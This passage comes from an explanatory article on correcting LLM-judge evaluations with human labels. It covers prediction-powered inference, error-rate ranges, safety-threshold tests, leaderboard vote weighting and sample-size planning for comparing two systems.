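In biology, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33.0 in the table. The whole interval is on the wrong side of zero, so a reader would confidently conclude that the weaker model was better.

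PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated the gap, and its interval just missed the true value. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, it estimated a similar gap of 13.7. PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when a judge is this poor, so both results may reflect the same unlucky sample of questions.

Fiedler recommends measuring J on each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, so the check gave no clear warning, yet the shared error rates still turned a tie into an apparent win for Qwen. The check may pass only because there are too few labels to detect a difference. It also requires labels for both systems, so borrowing error rates saves much less labeling.

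### Assuming only a range for the judge's errors

With very few labels, even a judge's error rates measured on the right system are unreliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces each exact error rate with a range. The method looks for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the human and judge labels most likely, while keeping the sensitivity and false-alarm rate within their ranges.

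The ranges come from the human labels. If people found 10 failures and the judge caught 8 of them, the method restricts the judge's sensitivity to between about 0.60 and 0.88. This is a 75% interval, so it will miss the true value fairly often. Shen and colleagues accept a little bias in exchange for less random error.

They tested this on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from Alpaca 7B. The average squared error was up to 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered the error by up to 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. Collecting about 40% more labels would give the same 30% reduction.

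If the ranges are wrong and don't adapt to the data, adding labels doesn't remove the bias, so an unrestricted method does better with enough labels. Taking a range from another system's judge carries this risk. When failures are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate does the most harm, because it applies to all the acceptable outputs.

### Testing whether a system is safe enough

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate how often the judge would flag outputs from a system exactly at that limit. They use this rate as the threshold, after lowering it to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates and in the judged sample.

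Suppose the limit on a system's failure rate is 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. The judge would flag 22.5% of outputs from a system at the limit. If the judge's error rates are estimated from 200 human labels that include 10 failures, and the judge scores 10,000 more outputs, the system passes only if the judge flags fewer than 18.3%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 4.4%. A test using only the 200 human labels would pass a system with a measured failure rate of up to 6.5%, so using the judge makes it harder for a safe system to pass. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02, the judge's cutoff would correspond to a true failure rate of 7.5%, and using the judge would make it easier for a safe system to pass.

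Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the judge helps. In their experiments, all the methods kept the chance of passing an unsafe system near the intended 5%, and PPI usually passed more of the safe ones. Their test has the advantage of showing which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem. The 5% guarantee in their theorem has an added error term that shrinks only as the number of labels grows, although they describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples. The approximation is weakest when failures are rare, which is when a safety test matters most. An evaluator who tries several judges must also use separate labels to choose between them, since otherwise the judge that scores best may do so by luck.

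### Rankings from unevenly collected votes

PPI assumes that people label a random sample, but public leaderboards often choose which pairs of systems to show, and may favor close contests, new models or models near the top. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would show that pair. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of appearing counts 25 times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance. Judge predictions on other prompts, weighted by the judge's quality, then reduce the random error.

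The researchers simulated a leaderboard of ten models with 10,000 votes and four rules for choosing which pairs to compare. For the worst of the 45 pairs, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true gap between the models 87% to 88% of the time. Intervals from standard PPI++ contained it 86% of the time when the leaderboard chose pairs almost evenly, but only 17% of the time under a rule resembling one that Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) described in 2025, and never when the leaderboard mostly showed the current top five models.

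Adding the judge to the votes reduced the average squared error by 30% to 36%, about as much as collecting 1.4 to 1.6 times as many votes would, which is again less than double. A preference model cast the votes, so this is another gold-model experiment. The method also requires the site to record the probability of showing each pair and keep it from shrinking to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that if that probability does shrink to zero, no well-behaved estimator can keep the usual precision for that pair, even with a good judge.

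### What published intervals leave out

An interval that reflects the real uncertainty in a ranking can be wide. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the first-place model could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Many benchmarks that use judges give no interval, or one that covers only the choice of prompts, like the ± 0.8 in the earlier table.

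Fiedler asks evaluators to say whether a score is raw or corrected, whose outputs the human labels cover, and which sources of randomness the interval includes. They should also publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals. If these look bad, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than pick the estimator that gives the most favorable answer.

Some methods offer guarantees without using human labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures how much a judge's scores change with irrelevant features such as formatting, then compresses the scores and adds random noise so that such changes rarely shift the results by more than a set amount. This makes the scores less falsely precise but doesn't bring them closer to human judgment, because the target is the score the same judge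 would have given without the bias, whether or not that score is correct.

### A labelling plan for a three-point gap

Suppose people would accept 80% of system A's answers and 83% of system B's, and an evaluator wants to find out which is better. To rely on the judge's agreement rate alone, the evaluator would need more than 98.5% agreement on each system, by the 2(1 − r) rule. With human labels, the number required for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, is

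n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.03²

where V is the variance of whatever the evaluator averages.

Giving both systems the same prompts saves the most labels. With separate prompts, V is 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30, and the evaluator needs about 2,630 labels per system. With shared prompts, the evaluator averages the difference between the two human verdicts on each prompt. If B alone passes on 9% of prompts and A alone on 6%, V is 0.15 and the evaluator needs 1,300 prompts.

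Both systems therefore answer the same 20,000 prompts, and a fixed judge scores every answer. The evaluator draws 200 prompts at random for a pilot, and raters label both answers to each without knowing which system wrote them. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts A's human verdict from B's, does the same with the judge's verdicts, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two differences. The rest of the plan depends on ρ:

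| Design | Prompts to label | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, no judge | 2,630 per system | 5,250 |
| Shared prompts, no judge | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Shared prompts, PPI with ρ = 0.5 | 990 | 1,980 |
| Shared prompts, PPI with ρ = 0.7 | 680 | 1,370 |

If ρ is below about 0.3, the judge saves less than a tenth of the labels and may not be worth using. A pilot of 200 prompts estimates a correlation of 0.5 only to within about 0.1, so a cautious evaluator would plan for 0.4 and label 1,100 prompts. The pilot labels can count towards the total, as long as the evaluator fixes that total before seeing which system is ahead.

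The evaluator then applies PPI to the differences between the two systems' scores, with a single weight. Dorner and colleagues point out that correcting each system separately and subtracting the results can be less precise, because errors the two systems share may cancel in the differences. But with more than two systems, choosing a separate weight for each pair can produce a ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A leaderboard should therefore use one weight per system.

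If the measured gap is 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1 point to about 5. That is enough to say that B is better, but not by how much. Halving the interval would take labels on more than 4,000 prompts.
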